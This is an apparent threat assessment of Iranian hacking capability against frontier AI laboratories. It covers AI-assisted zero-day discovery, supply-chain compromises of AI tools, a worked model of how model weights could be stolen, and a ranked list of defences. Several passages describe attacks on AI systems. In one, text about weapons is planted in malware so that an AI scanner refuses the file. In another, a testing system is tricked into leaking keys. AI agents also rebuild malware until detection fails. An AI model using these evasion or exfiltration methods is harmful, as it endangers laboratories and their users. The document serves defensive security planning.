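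A model can learn a published technique from its training data, and an attacker can try it on thousands of organisations until one proves vulnerable. Finding a new flaw takes repeated testing, which is easiest on a private copy of the software. Attackers can get a copy of a commercial firewall's software and let a model work on it for weeks without the eventual victim noticing. They can't buy the system that a laboratory built to approve access to its weights. Unless they steal its source code, they have to probe the live system, and each failed attempt may alert the security staff. AI is therefore likely to weaken the edge of a hardened network before the core.

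AI has already begun to find new flaws in commercial products and free software. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes was developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale against a popular tool for administering computers, and Google may have stopped them in time. The exploit skipped the second login step but still required a valid password. The flaw came from a developer's mistaken assumption about what the program could trust. Older automated tools mostly look for crashes and dangerous inputs, so they tend to miss such mistakes, but a language model can notice that one part of the code contradicts the purpose of another.

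A second case is more troubling for an estimate of Iran's capability. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. The group's system reverse-engineered the software of network appliances, proposed possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in the group's lab, partly while the members were away. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. If a quarter of them were real, that would still be about three a month, or 36 a year. Google attributed at least ten exploited zero-days to all Chinese espionage groups combined in 2025. The figures are not strictly comparable, because hackers do not use every flaw they find, but RAND's experts expected states to have a supply of that size.

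Iran also recruits hackers from its universities, and nothing in Anthropic's description of the method is obviously beyond a good Iranian team. But no Iranian group is publicly known to have used it. Google's account of how hackers use AI to research flaws names Chinese and North Korean groups and criminals. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Iranian groups would probably copy this first, since they already depend on known flaws. An exploit that is ready on day 1 instead of day 5 would expose even an organisation that patches on day 2.

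In RAND's scores, zero-days separate OC3 operations from OC2 ones far more clearly than known flaws do. AI could therefore help a mediocre team most with zero-days, where Iran is weakest. On present evidence, AI moves Iran's exploit skill towards the upper end of OC3, but not yet into OC4. A firmly attributed Iranian zero-day in 2027 would be much less surprising than one in 2024 would have been.

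### Speed and concealment inside a network

AI has also changed what attackers do after they break in, though the best examples come from Russian hackers and criminals. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation it links to Midnight Blizzard, the group that guessed the password to an old Microsoft test account. The operators had AI agents test their malware against security products and, when one detected it, rebuild the malware until it went unnoticed. A less careful group could hide its programs the same way, but this wouldn't help if it left a server open to the public.

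Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal network that steals data for ransom, worked much faster than any known Iranian group. In one case they went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. The Iranian groups UNC1549 and Lemon Sandstorm spent months in their victims' networks, which gave the victims time to notice them. If AI let an Iranian team do the same work in an afternoon, the team would be much more likely to finish before anyone noticed, at least where the data was not behind a separate barrier.

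However, Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found and writes that none of the hacking depended on an entirely new technique. The hackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing. Humans directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

The ability to organise AI agents may matter more than technical skill. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that this ability is now the better way to tell high-risk users from low-risk ones. CyberAv3ngers' use of LiteLLM, a tool that connects to several models, could be an early step towards it, but installing the tool is far simpler than running a long intrusion with those models.

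### Models that no company monitors

Outsiders know about many of these cases because an AI company could examine how its customers used its models. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the Iranian propagandists it identified in September registered through VPNs and foreign phone numbers. They named their employers and roles in their conversations.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, remove this source of evidence. Hamdi Malik argues in The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* that Iran can run such models on its own computers, where the developer can't monitor their use. He points to a weapons cell in Houthi-held Yemen that used Claude and built simulation software that would keep working offline if the cell lost access to Claude. The cell had evidently prepared for a ban, though it had not replaced Claude with an open-weight model.

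A shortage of computing power limits what Iran can do this way. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Iran is less able to develop AI, partly because the war has destroyed infrastructure. But running a finished model takes much less equipment than training one, and hackers can rent servers abroad or take over someone else's. Ynet describes a Chinese group, UNC6508, that runs open-weight models on its victims' cloud accounts, at their expense.

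Open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones, so Iranian groups relying on them would get a given ability later than paying customers of a leading laboratory. That delay offers little protection. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, so the hackers in its report did all of this with weaker ones. Once open-weight models match those weaker models, no company will be able to ban the people using them. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the value of monitoring, but that does not affect its point about the weaker models.

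### The same tools in defenders' hands

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Google uses an agent called Big Sleep to search software for unknown flaws and another system, CodeMender, to repair them automatically. Defenders have some advantages over attackers, including the source code, permission to test the real system and knowledge of which accounts should have access to what.

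Attackers have begun to interfere with these tools. According to Ynet, a criminal group hid text in its malicious code about making biological or nuclear weapons. An AI scanner that reached the forbidden text refused to process the file, so the code went unchecked.

Finding a flaw also doesn't protect an organisation until it installs the patch. AI will probably widen the gap in security between organisations that patch within two days and those that take a month, because attackers will turn each published patch into an exploit sooner. Iranian groups would gain most against the slow organisations, where they already do well.

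### What money can buy

Iran might not need to find its own zero-days, because it could buy them. Surveillance vendors accounted for more of the zero-days Google attributed in 2025 than any other group. Price is not a serious obstacle. Fokker and Fernández Provecho report that Pay2Key, a ransomware operation they tie to Lemon Sandstorm, took more than $4 million from over 50 attacks within four months of its launch. Its organisers share the profits with the attackers, but even half of that sum would buy any exploit except the most expensive at the prices RAND reported.

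Sanctions and politics are bigger obstacles. In 2025, the United States expanded its secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies for doing business with Iran. A vendor would risk losing all its European and American customers over a single sale to Tehran. Some of the best-known vendors, such as NSO Group, are Israeli and need their government's permission to export. These obstacles matter much less to an independent broker who accepts cryptocurrency through an intermediary. There is no public case of Iran buying a zero-day this way, but both buyer and seller would have good reasons to hide one.

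A tool bought from a surveillance vendor would also be poorly suited to the task, since these companies concentrate on phones and browsers, according to Charrier and colleagues. Such a tool would help Iran most in gaining access through people, by exposing a researcher's messages and contacts.

Exploits may also circulate among criminals. In July 2025 a Russian criminal group used a zero-day in WinRAR, a program for opening compressed files. Google's evidence, some of it from underground activity, indicates that other groups exploited the same flaw in the same period. The groups may have bought the exploit from the same seller, but the evidence does not establish this.

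Criminals more often sell ready-made access than new flaws. The ShinyHunters groups in Anthropic's report collected passwords, keys and session tokens, tested them and graded them for resale. After breaching a software provider, one group extracted more than 2,100 sets of tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anyone who bought a working token could enter an account without phishing its owner, even if the owner used a hardware key.

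Iranian groups could easily take this route, since MuddyWater already uses malware supplied by criminals. It would improve their access through people more than buying a single exploit would improve their exploit skill, because it offers a way around the login defence that usually stops them. It would still help only modestly against a hardened target, where sessions expire quickly and a login from an unfamiliar machine attracts attention.

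A 2026 case suggests what such access yields at AI companies. A Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing the keys it used to query several companies' models. The attacker then targeted about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, all of which failed. Anthropic reports that its own systems were never breached. A company is not an impartial judge of its own security, but the leak of customer keys without the guarded model matches the general pattern.

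### Help from Russia and China

Analysts told Cybersecurity Dive that Iran has worked closely with Russia and China to improve its AI capabilities. Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, thinks Iran could ask China for more help. He also suggests that Iranian hackers may run Chinese models inside leading coding tools such as Claude Code, as some Chinese hackers do. They would not need China's help to do this, because anyone can download several of the best Chinese models.

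The evidence for transfers of hacking tools is much weaker. MuddyWater got CastleRAT from criminals, so its use of that malware is little evidence that the Russian state helped it. No public report shows Moscow or Beijing giving an Iranian group a zero-day. If either had supplied zero-days early in the war, at least one would probably have become public during nine months of heavy Iranian activity. The lack of a public case is only moderate evidence against a transfer, because Iran could be keeping a valuable exploit for an important target.

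Both countries also have reasons to refuse. A zero-day loses most of its value once defenders discover it, and Iranian groups that leave their own servers open would be risky to trust with one. China also has its own hackers working on related targets. Ynet reports that one group, UNC6508, steals AI research from academic, medical and military institutions in North America. If China wanted a laboratory's secrets, it would probably use a group like that before equipping an Iranian one.

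Either country could more easily give less valuable help, such as telling Iran which of a company's suppliers was vulnerable or handing over access to a network that its own hackers had finished with. Investigators might never learn of it. A gift of several good exploits would raise Iran on the exploit test faster than anything else, because Iran would need no new skill. Such a gift seems unlikely, and on present evidence allied help changes the estimate very little.

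### The war's damage and the attacks since

Fokker and Fernández Provecho wrote on 5 March 2026, five days after the war began, that the American and Israeli strikes had heavily degraded Iran's cyber capabilities. The claim was reasonable because the strikes had hit senior leaders, including parts of the IRGC and the MOIS, but nobody could yet have known how many operators or servers had survived. Their own conclusion was more cautious and mentioned only potential degradation, reorganisation or pauses. They also noted unconfirmed claims that people behind CyberAv3ngers had been killed, and warned that a quiet period would not mean Iran had lost its capability.

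The quiet period was short. CipherWatch's *Iranian-Affiliated Hackers Target US Water, Energy and Government Facilities via Internet-Exposed PLCs* (2026) reports that American agencies warned on 7 April that Iranian-affiliated hackers were attacking industrial controllers, and that victims had confirmed disruption. In August Anomali reported that APT42's infrastructure was active across 17 countries. Sabin lists suspected Iranian attacks in the summer on American water systems and on refrigeration at military shops, then a wave of attacks across Europe in November. American officials are investigating possible Iranian links to attacks on as many as 50 commercial ships.

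The strikes did not stop Iranian hacking. But most of these attacks needed few skilled people, so they are weak evidence that the best teams survived intact. UNC1549's wartime backdoor is stronger evidence because it required careful engineering. Between August and October, Recorded Future also saw activity linked to CyberAv3ngers aimed at firewalls that protect industrial networks in six Middle Eastern countries. Those firewalls are harder targets than exposed controllers, though Sabin does not report that the group breached any.

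Some of the war's damage would take longer to appear. Losing an experienced developer might mean fewer new tools a year later, which would not show up in a count of attacks. The war also takes up hackers' time, since a team that spends the summer attacking water plants can't also study one well-defended company. Tehran could still find enough people for an OC4 operation against a target it valued enough, but doing so is now harder.

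War also gives the surviving operators practice. Markus Mueller, of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, told Sabin that Iranian-aligned groups had recently been saying less about their operations while adopting new tools and techniques. They may have become better at secrecy, or they may have been told to keep quiet. According to Malik, a senior adviser to the IRGC's commander said in August that the force had orders to prepare for operations on enemy territory far from Iran. If true, this could strengthen the physical and human side of an OC4 operation, but a public threat in wartime is poor evidence that the IRGC has a working network abroad.

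So far the war has changed the likelihood of an Iranian attack much more than the skill behind it. It has probably made long, patient operations somewhat harder to staff, and quick, disruptive ones more common. An intrusion that began after February 2026 and went undetected for months in a well-monitored network would be the best evidence that the most capable teams survived the strikes, but it could easily take another year to become public.

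## Applying the assessment to a frontier laboratory

No public report describes an Iranian attempt to break into a frontier laboratory's systems. In the known cases, Iranian operators misused the laboratories' models. Mint's *US-Iran war* describes some who used Claude to collect public information on American naval forces, profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, and make malware harder to recognise. They needed an account to do this, but did not need to break into Anthropic's network.

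The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried. A laboratory gains little by announcing that it blocked a phishing message, and it may never learn who sent one. An outsider told OpenAI about the best-documented attempt to hack its staff.

### Attacks on AI companies and their suppliers

OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes a phishing attempt against the company's employees. In May 2024 an outside source warned OpenAI that SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, was sending malicious emails to employees' work and private addresses. The hackers posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help. Opening the attached file would have displayed a list of ChatGPT error messages while installing a program that gave the hackers control of the computer. OpenAI found that its security systems had kept the emails out of work inboxes. It reports no result for the private addresses, which a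 company's mail filters don't protect.

Hackers linked to China have also used a laboratory's name in phishing. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* that the security company Proofpoint identified phishing campaigns aimed at the cloud accounts of American AI policy experts. These experts work outside the laboratories, but their inboxes may contain messages from laboratory staff.

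In March 2026 criminals reached AI companies through LiteLLM, the free gateway that CyberAv3ngers apparently set up for its own use. LiteLLM often stores the keys to the AI models it connects to. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, report in *Security Townhall Updates* that the attackers published two malicious versions on 24 March, which stayed available for about 40 minutes. They trace the compromise to Trivy, a tool that checks software for security problems. LiteLLM's build system did not restrict Trivy to a known version, so it ran a compromised copy. Every step of the build shared one environment, so that copy could read the passwords for publishing LiteLLM.

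Developers download LiteLLM millions of times a day. Even at one million a day, about 28,000 downloads would have occurred in those forty minutes. Systems set to use an older version would not have been affected.

One victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) that the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

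Investigators blame the LiteLLM attack on TeamPCP, a criminal group. The Record's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* reports that Australian police have charged two alleged members, aged 21 and 23. Police estimate that the whole campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations and exposed more than 500,000 credentials, with at least 300 gigabytes of data stolen. Lapsus$ claims to have taken far more than 300 gigabytes from Mercor alone. Lapsus$ may have exaggerated, or the police may not have counted all the stolen data.

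In May, malicious code in TanStack, another developer tool on The Record's list of TeamPCP targets, infected two OpenAI employees' computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the code stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories they could access. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) states that the company found no evidence of harm to user data, production systems or intellectual property. OpenAI still began replacing the certificates that mark its Mac programs as genuine. A thief with such a certificate could pass off malware as an OpenAI program, much as the DigiNotar hacker's forged certificates could pass off a fake website as Google's.

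Microsoft investigated three other break-ins, in which the attackers probably exploited AI tools exposed to the internet. They collected keys to AI models at a LiteLLM gateway and then opened its database. They altered RAGFlow, which answers questions from a company's documents, so that it sent them every new key entered. They also broke into Kestra, which automates workflows, and installed software to mine cryptocurrency there and on the LiteLLM server. Microsoft does not name the attackers, but the mining suggests criminals, because spies have good reason not to attract attention by overloading a server.

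An attacker with a stolen key can use a model at somebody else's expense but can't copy its weights. No report of these attacks mentions stolen weights. Still, a good Iranian team could use the same methods. MuddyWater already scans for flaws in AI tools, although no Iranian group is known to have planted malicious code in a widely used software package.

### Staff accounts

A laboratory's defences can be divided into three layers, with staff accounts on the outside, peripheral systems and suppliers in the middle, and the model weights at the centre.

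Iranian hackers would probably approach an AI laboratory's staff under a false identity. Gulf News' *Fake jobs, hidden malware* reports that during the war they posed as recruiters to reach software engineers with deep access to company networks. One advertisement, apparently written with AI, offered a senior engineering job at an American airline. The hackers also used video-conferencing software that contained malicious code. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, believes they breached none of the aviation, oil or gas firms they targeted. Engineers at AI laboratories would be natural targets for the same trick because real recruiters contact them.

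Hardware keys protect the login if weaker methods are switched off, but they don't stop infected video software, so the laboratory also needs to limit which programs its laptops can run. Its help desk must check identities carefully before replacing a lost key. Gulf News reports that the head of an aviation security group told CNN his members had seen attackers abuse help desks to obtain credentials.

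Signs that these controls have failed include a replacement key that the employee never requested, a new recovery address, and a session that continues from another machine. The laboratory can't watch for these signs in employees' private accounts, and Iranian hackers would very probably get into some of them. They might also keep access to a work account long enough to copy email and shared documents.

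### Peripheral systems and suppliers

The Iranian methods best suited to a frontier laboratory are MuddyWater's scanning and UNC1549's attacks through suppliers. A laboratory has many small, half-forgotten systems that scanning could find, and it depends on companies such as Mercor, whose defences it doesn't control.

Microsoft recommends protecting AI gateways as carefully as the most sensitive stores of passwords. The gateways' management pages should not be open to the internet, and each team should have its own key with a spending limit. A thief who steals one key can then do less damage, and the laboratory can cancel that key without interrupting other teams' work.

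For software packages, Dholakia and Jaff plan to pin exact versions and wait before installing new ones. A one-day wait would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM. But waiting can also delay the fix for a flaw that MuddyWater is already scanning for. A sensible compromise is to delay routine updates by several days and install urgent security fixes within two days, after somebody has checked where they came from.

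A control has probably failed if a gateway starts running commands of its own, connects to an unfamiliar server or uses a model far more than usual. If the breach is at a supplier, the laboratory may see no sign of it until the supplier reports it. Iranian hackers could plausibly succeed in this ring even against a laboratory that protects its weights well, because they can choose the weakest of many systems and companies.

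### The weights

To reach the model weights, Iranian hackers would need to combine methods that they have mostly shown separately. UNC1549 is good at collecting administrators' passwords and UNC1860 at staying in networks undetected, but neither is publicly known to have taken files from the most protected part of a network.

The most useful control is to keep the weights in a separate area that has its own accounts and requires a second person to approve access. Restricted interfaces and output limits add obstacles. Warning signs would include an approval that the supposed approver doesn't remember, or more traffic from a server than its answers require. A gap in the logs also deserves immediate investigation, because UNC1860 has a tool that pauses Windows event logging.

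### A worked estimate

Simple arithmetic can show how these controls work together. Every input below is an assumption, and none comes from measurements of a real laboratory.

Suppose an Iranian group makes 20 phishing attempts, each with a 5% chance of capturing a staff account. The chance of at least one success is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). If better training and hardware keys cut the chance per attempt to 1%, it is 18%. To reach the weights, the group must then get past three barriers:

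- The device barrier. The group turns the account into a working session on the laboratory's research systems (10%).
- The approval barrier. It enters the separate area for weights, despite the extra login and the second person's approval (5%).
- The interface barrier. It finds a way to read the files themselves (20%).

If the barriers are independent, the group gets past all three 0.1% of the time. With a 64% chance of capturing an account, its overall chance of reaching readable weights is about 0.06%, or one in 1,600. But if the captured account belongs to someone with standing access to the separate area, the approval barrier no longer applies and the chance rises to 1.3%, or about one in 78. Twenty attempts aimed at the few people with such access are therefore more dangerous than 20 spread across random employees.

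Multiplying the probabilities understates the risk when the barriers can fail together. Suppose the staff login, the approval system and the interface all rely on one central directory of accounts. An intruder who gains administrator control of the directory can create a user, approve that user's request and grant permission to read the files. If a group holding a staff account has a 2% chance of gaining this control, its overall chance of success rises from 0.06% to about 1.3%. Improving the interface would then help very little, because nearly all the risk comes from the directory.

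The phishing attempts may also succeed or fail together, which in this case would help the laboratory. For example, there could be an 80% chance that no attempt can work and a 20% chance that the laboratory has left open a weak login method, which would give each attempt a 25% chance of success. Each attempt would still have a 5% chance overall, but the group's chance of at least one success would be about 20%, compared with 64% if the attempts were independent.

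The group must then copy the files. One terabyte takes 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, but 100 days at 10 gigabytes a day. If the laboratory has a 2% chance each day of noticing the slow transfer, the group has only a 13% chance of finishing unseen (0.98^100). That lowers the 0.06% to about 0.009%, or one in 12,000. The fast transfer would then suit the group better only if the laboratory were less than 87% likely to notice it. Better monitoring has a large effect on the slow transfer because the risk of detection recurs every day. At 5% a day, the group would finish unseen only 0.6% of the time.

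The table repeats the calculation for a weaker laboratory and for attackers helped by AI. The weaker laboratory uses login codes, has poorly separated systems and doesn't limit outgoing data, so the copying takes about a day and has an assumed 10% chance of being noticed.

| Assumption | Strong laboratory | Strong laboratory, AI-helped attackers | Weaker laboratory | Weaker laboratory, AI-helped attackers |
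|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing attempts | 20 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Success of each attempt | 5% | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Getting past the device barrier | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Getting past the approval barrier | 5% | 7% | 30% | 40% |
| Getting past the interface barrier | 20% | 25% | 50% | 60% |
| Finishing the copy unseen | 13% | 13% | 90% | 90% |
| Result: weights stolen | 0.009% | 0.05% | 5% | 13% |

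AI raises the number of attempts fivefold because long conversations take up much of a phishing team's time. Check Point told the Financial Times that someone in Tehran would find it hard to pass for a Californian over a month of conversation (cited in Gupta, *Iranian are weaponizing ChatGPT and Gemini for cyberattacks*). A language model makes that much easier. The AI-assisted profiling used on hundreds of Israelis could also be used on a laboratory's staff. Anthropic (2026) similarly considers it a more pronounced risk that attackers can work faster and more widely with fewer resources than that they will develop exploits on a large scale.

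Additional phishing attempts soon add little, though. In the strong laboratory, 100 attempts raise the chance of capturing an account from 64% to 99%, and most of the fivefold increase in the result comes from the assumption that AI also weakens the barriers. The laboratory's own security has a much greater effect, as the weaker laboratory is about 600 times as likely to lose its weights to the same attackers.

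These results are very sensitive to the inputs. If attackers are twice as likely to pass each of the strong laboratory's three barriers as assumed, the result is eight times as high. The calculation also covers only attacks that begin with phishing. Malicious code in a package that runs on a research server could start beyond the device barrier. A 10% chance of this happening would give the attackers a 0.1% chance of reaching readable weights, more than all 20 phishing attempts combined.

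### Routes around the barriers

A recruited insider may already have the access that hackers struggle to obtain. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who can read the weights has a 0.1% chance of agreeing to help Iran. The chance that at least one agrees is 2% with 20 such people and 39% with 500. Even if the insider must copy the files slowly, with the same 13% chance of finishing unseen, Iran has about a 0.3% chance of getting the weights from the group of 20, which is about 30 times the strong laboratory's figure for phishing. This explains why some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce access to the low tens of people.

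A recent American case shows what an insider with ordinary access can take. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes charges that three engineers stole processor secrets from Google and other companies, taking some of the secrets to Iran. Google's security systems detected one engineer's activity, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. Prosecutors allege that she and her husband then photographed hundreds of screens of confidential information over several months. They allegedly took about 24 photographs of his work screen the night before the couple flew to Iran. No court has ruled on the allegations, and the announcement does not accuse the Iranian government of directing the engineers.

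Photographing a screen bypasses limits on outgoing data, but it is far too slow for stealing model weights. If one screen shows 5,000 characters, copying a terabyte would take 200 million photographs, or more than 30 years at one every five seconds. A few dozen photographs could, however, capture the design of a new training method.

Iran might also try to get its own people hired by a laboratory. Unit 42's researchers say Iranian hackers increasingly pose as job applicants as well as recruiters, much as North Koreans do. Background checks and identity verification are the main defences during hiring. After that, a laboratory can limit what new employees see and look for people who open many files unrelated to their work.

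A laboratory's cloud host is a second way around the barriers. Frontier models often run in another company's data centres, as Claude does on Amazon's AWS. Lemon Sandstorm reached the virtualisation systems of an infrastructure operator, from which it might have copied whole servers. A major cloud company is a much harder target, and no Iranian group is known to have reached those systems at one. Confidential computing would protect the model's files if the laboratory kept the keys. An unexplained copy of a server's disk would be a sign of an intrusion.

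A partner with its own copy of the weights can undo the laboratory's security if its defences are weaker. If the laboratory has the strong defences in the table and the partner has the weaker ones, the combined chance of theft is about 5%, almost all of it from the partner. The safest arrangement is to let partners use the model without giving them the weights. If a partner must have a copy, the laboratory should require it to adopt the laboratory's own controls and send testers to check them.

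A partner that has no copy of a model can still give outsiders a way to use it. In April 2026, a few members of a private Discord chat reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for an outside contractor, which helped the group get in. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had found no evidence that the access extended beyond the vendor's environment. The group used the model but did not steal its weights. An Iranian group with the same access could have used one of the most capable models available without going through the normal customer checks.

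### Research, customer data and service

Research ideas are exposed in all three rings. The Mercor breach may have revealed how several laboratories train their models, although Nolan describes the reports about customers' secret projects as unconfirmed. Iran would gain less from such methods than China would, but it could publish them to embarrass an American company.

Customer data may be more useful to Tehran than the research or the weights. Its hackers have spied on dissidents since at least 2009, and people tell chatbots about their work, travel and private lives. A breach that exposed conversations could identify sources and government critics without transferring terabytes of data. Laboratories can reduce the damage by deleting old conversations, storing the rest separately from customers' names, and giving few employees access. An employee account that searches for particular customers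 without a support request would be a strong warning sign.

Iran has already damaged data centres, a kind of infrastructure that laboratories depend on. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iranian drones or missiles hit three AWS data centres in early March 2026, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The attacks took the centres offline and disrupted banks, payments and business software across the region. *Iran Threatens Destruction of Stargate AI Data Center in Abu Dhabi* (OECD, 2026) describes a later threat by the Revolutionary Guard to destroy a $30 billion site backed by OpenAI and other companies. The site had not been attacked at the time of that April report.

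Fortune (2026) reports that Iran is also using hacking against data centres. Cooling would be an obvious target, since disabling some of a data centre's chillers could take it fully offline, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, noted after the missile strikes. France blames the IRGC for the October attack on refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French shops. The same method might fail against a well-run data centre, which should not expose its controllers to the internet. But tampering with controllers is much closer than stealing weights to what Iranian hackers are known to have done. Sabin reports that Recorded Future also saw signs that CyberAv3ngers wants to target surveillance cameras, which could help somebody watch a site before an attack.

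Backup capacity in another region protects the service against both missiles and hackers, but it may require another copy of the weights at a second site, which the laboratory would also have to protect.

### The order in which defences pay

The best next investment depends on the laboratory's starting point. The table shows the effect of each improvement for the weaker laboratory in the worked example, against attackers without AI help.

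| Improvement to the weaker laboratory | Chance of losing the weights |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2% |
| Hardware keys, cutting phishing success from 15% to 5% per attempt | 3.5% |
| Separate accounts and approval, cutting the chance of passing that barrier from 30% to 5% | 0.9% |
| Output limits and monitoring, cutting the chance of copying unseen from 90% to 13% | 0.8% |
| All of these | 0.09% |

Hardware keys do the least for the weights because the hackers have 20 chances to capture an account. They should still come first, since a laboratory can issue them in weeks and they protect email and research documents from the method Iranian hackers use best. Work on the slower projects should begin at the same time. Against Iranian hackers, a reasonable order is:

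1. Give all staff hardware keys, switch off weaker login methods and make the help desk verify anyone who asks for a replacement.
2. List every exposed device and AI tool, patch serious flaws within two days and replace permanent keys with short-lived ones.
3. Remove unnecessary copies of the weights, cut the number of people who can read them and put the remaining copies behind separate accounts and a second person's approval.
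4. Limit outgoing data from those systems and have people watch for unusual transfers at all hours.
5. Apply the same rules to cloud hosts and partners, then have an outside team try to steal the weights by any route, including with an insider's access.

Shielded rooms and staff living on site can wait if Iran is the laboratory's only concern, because Iran has shown little ability to carry out the operations these measures are meant to stop. A laboratory that also expects a determined Chinese operation has reason to consider them much sooner.
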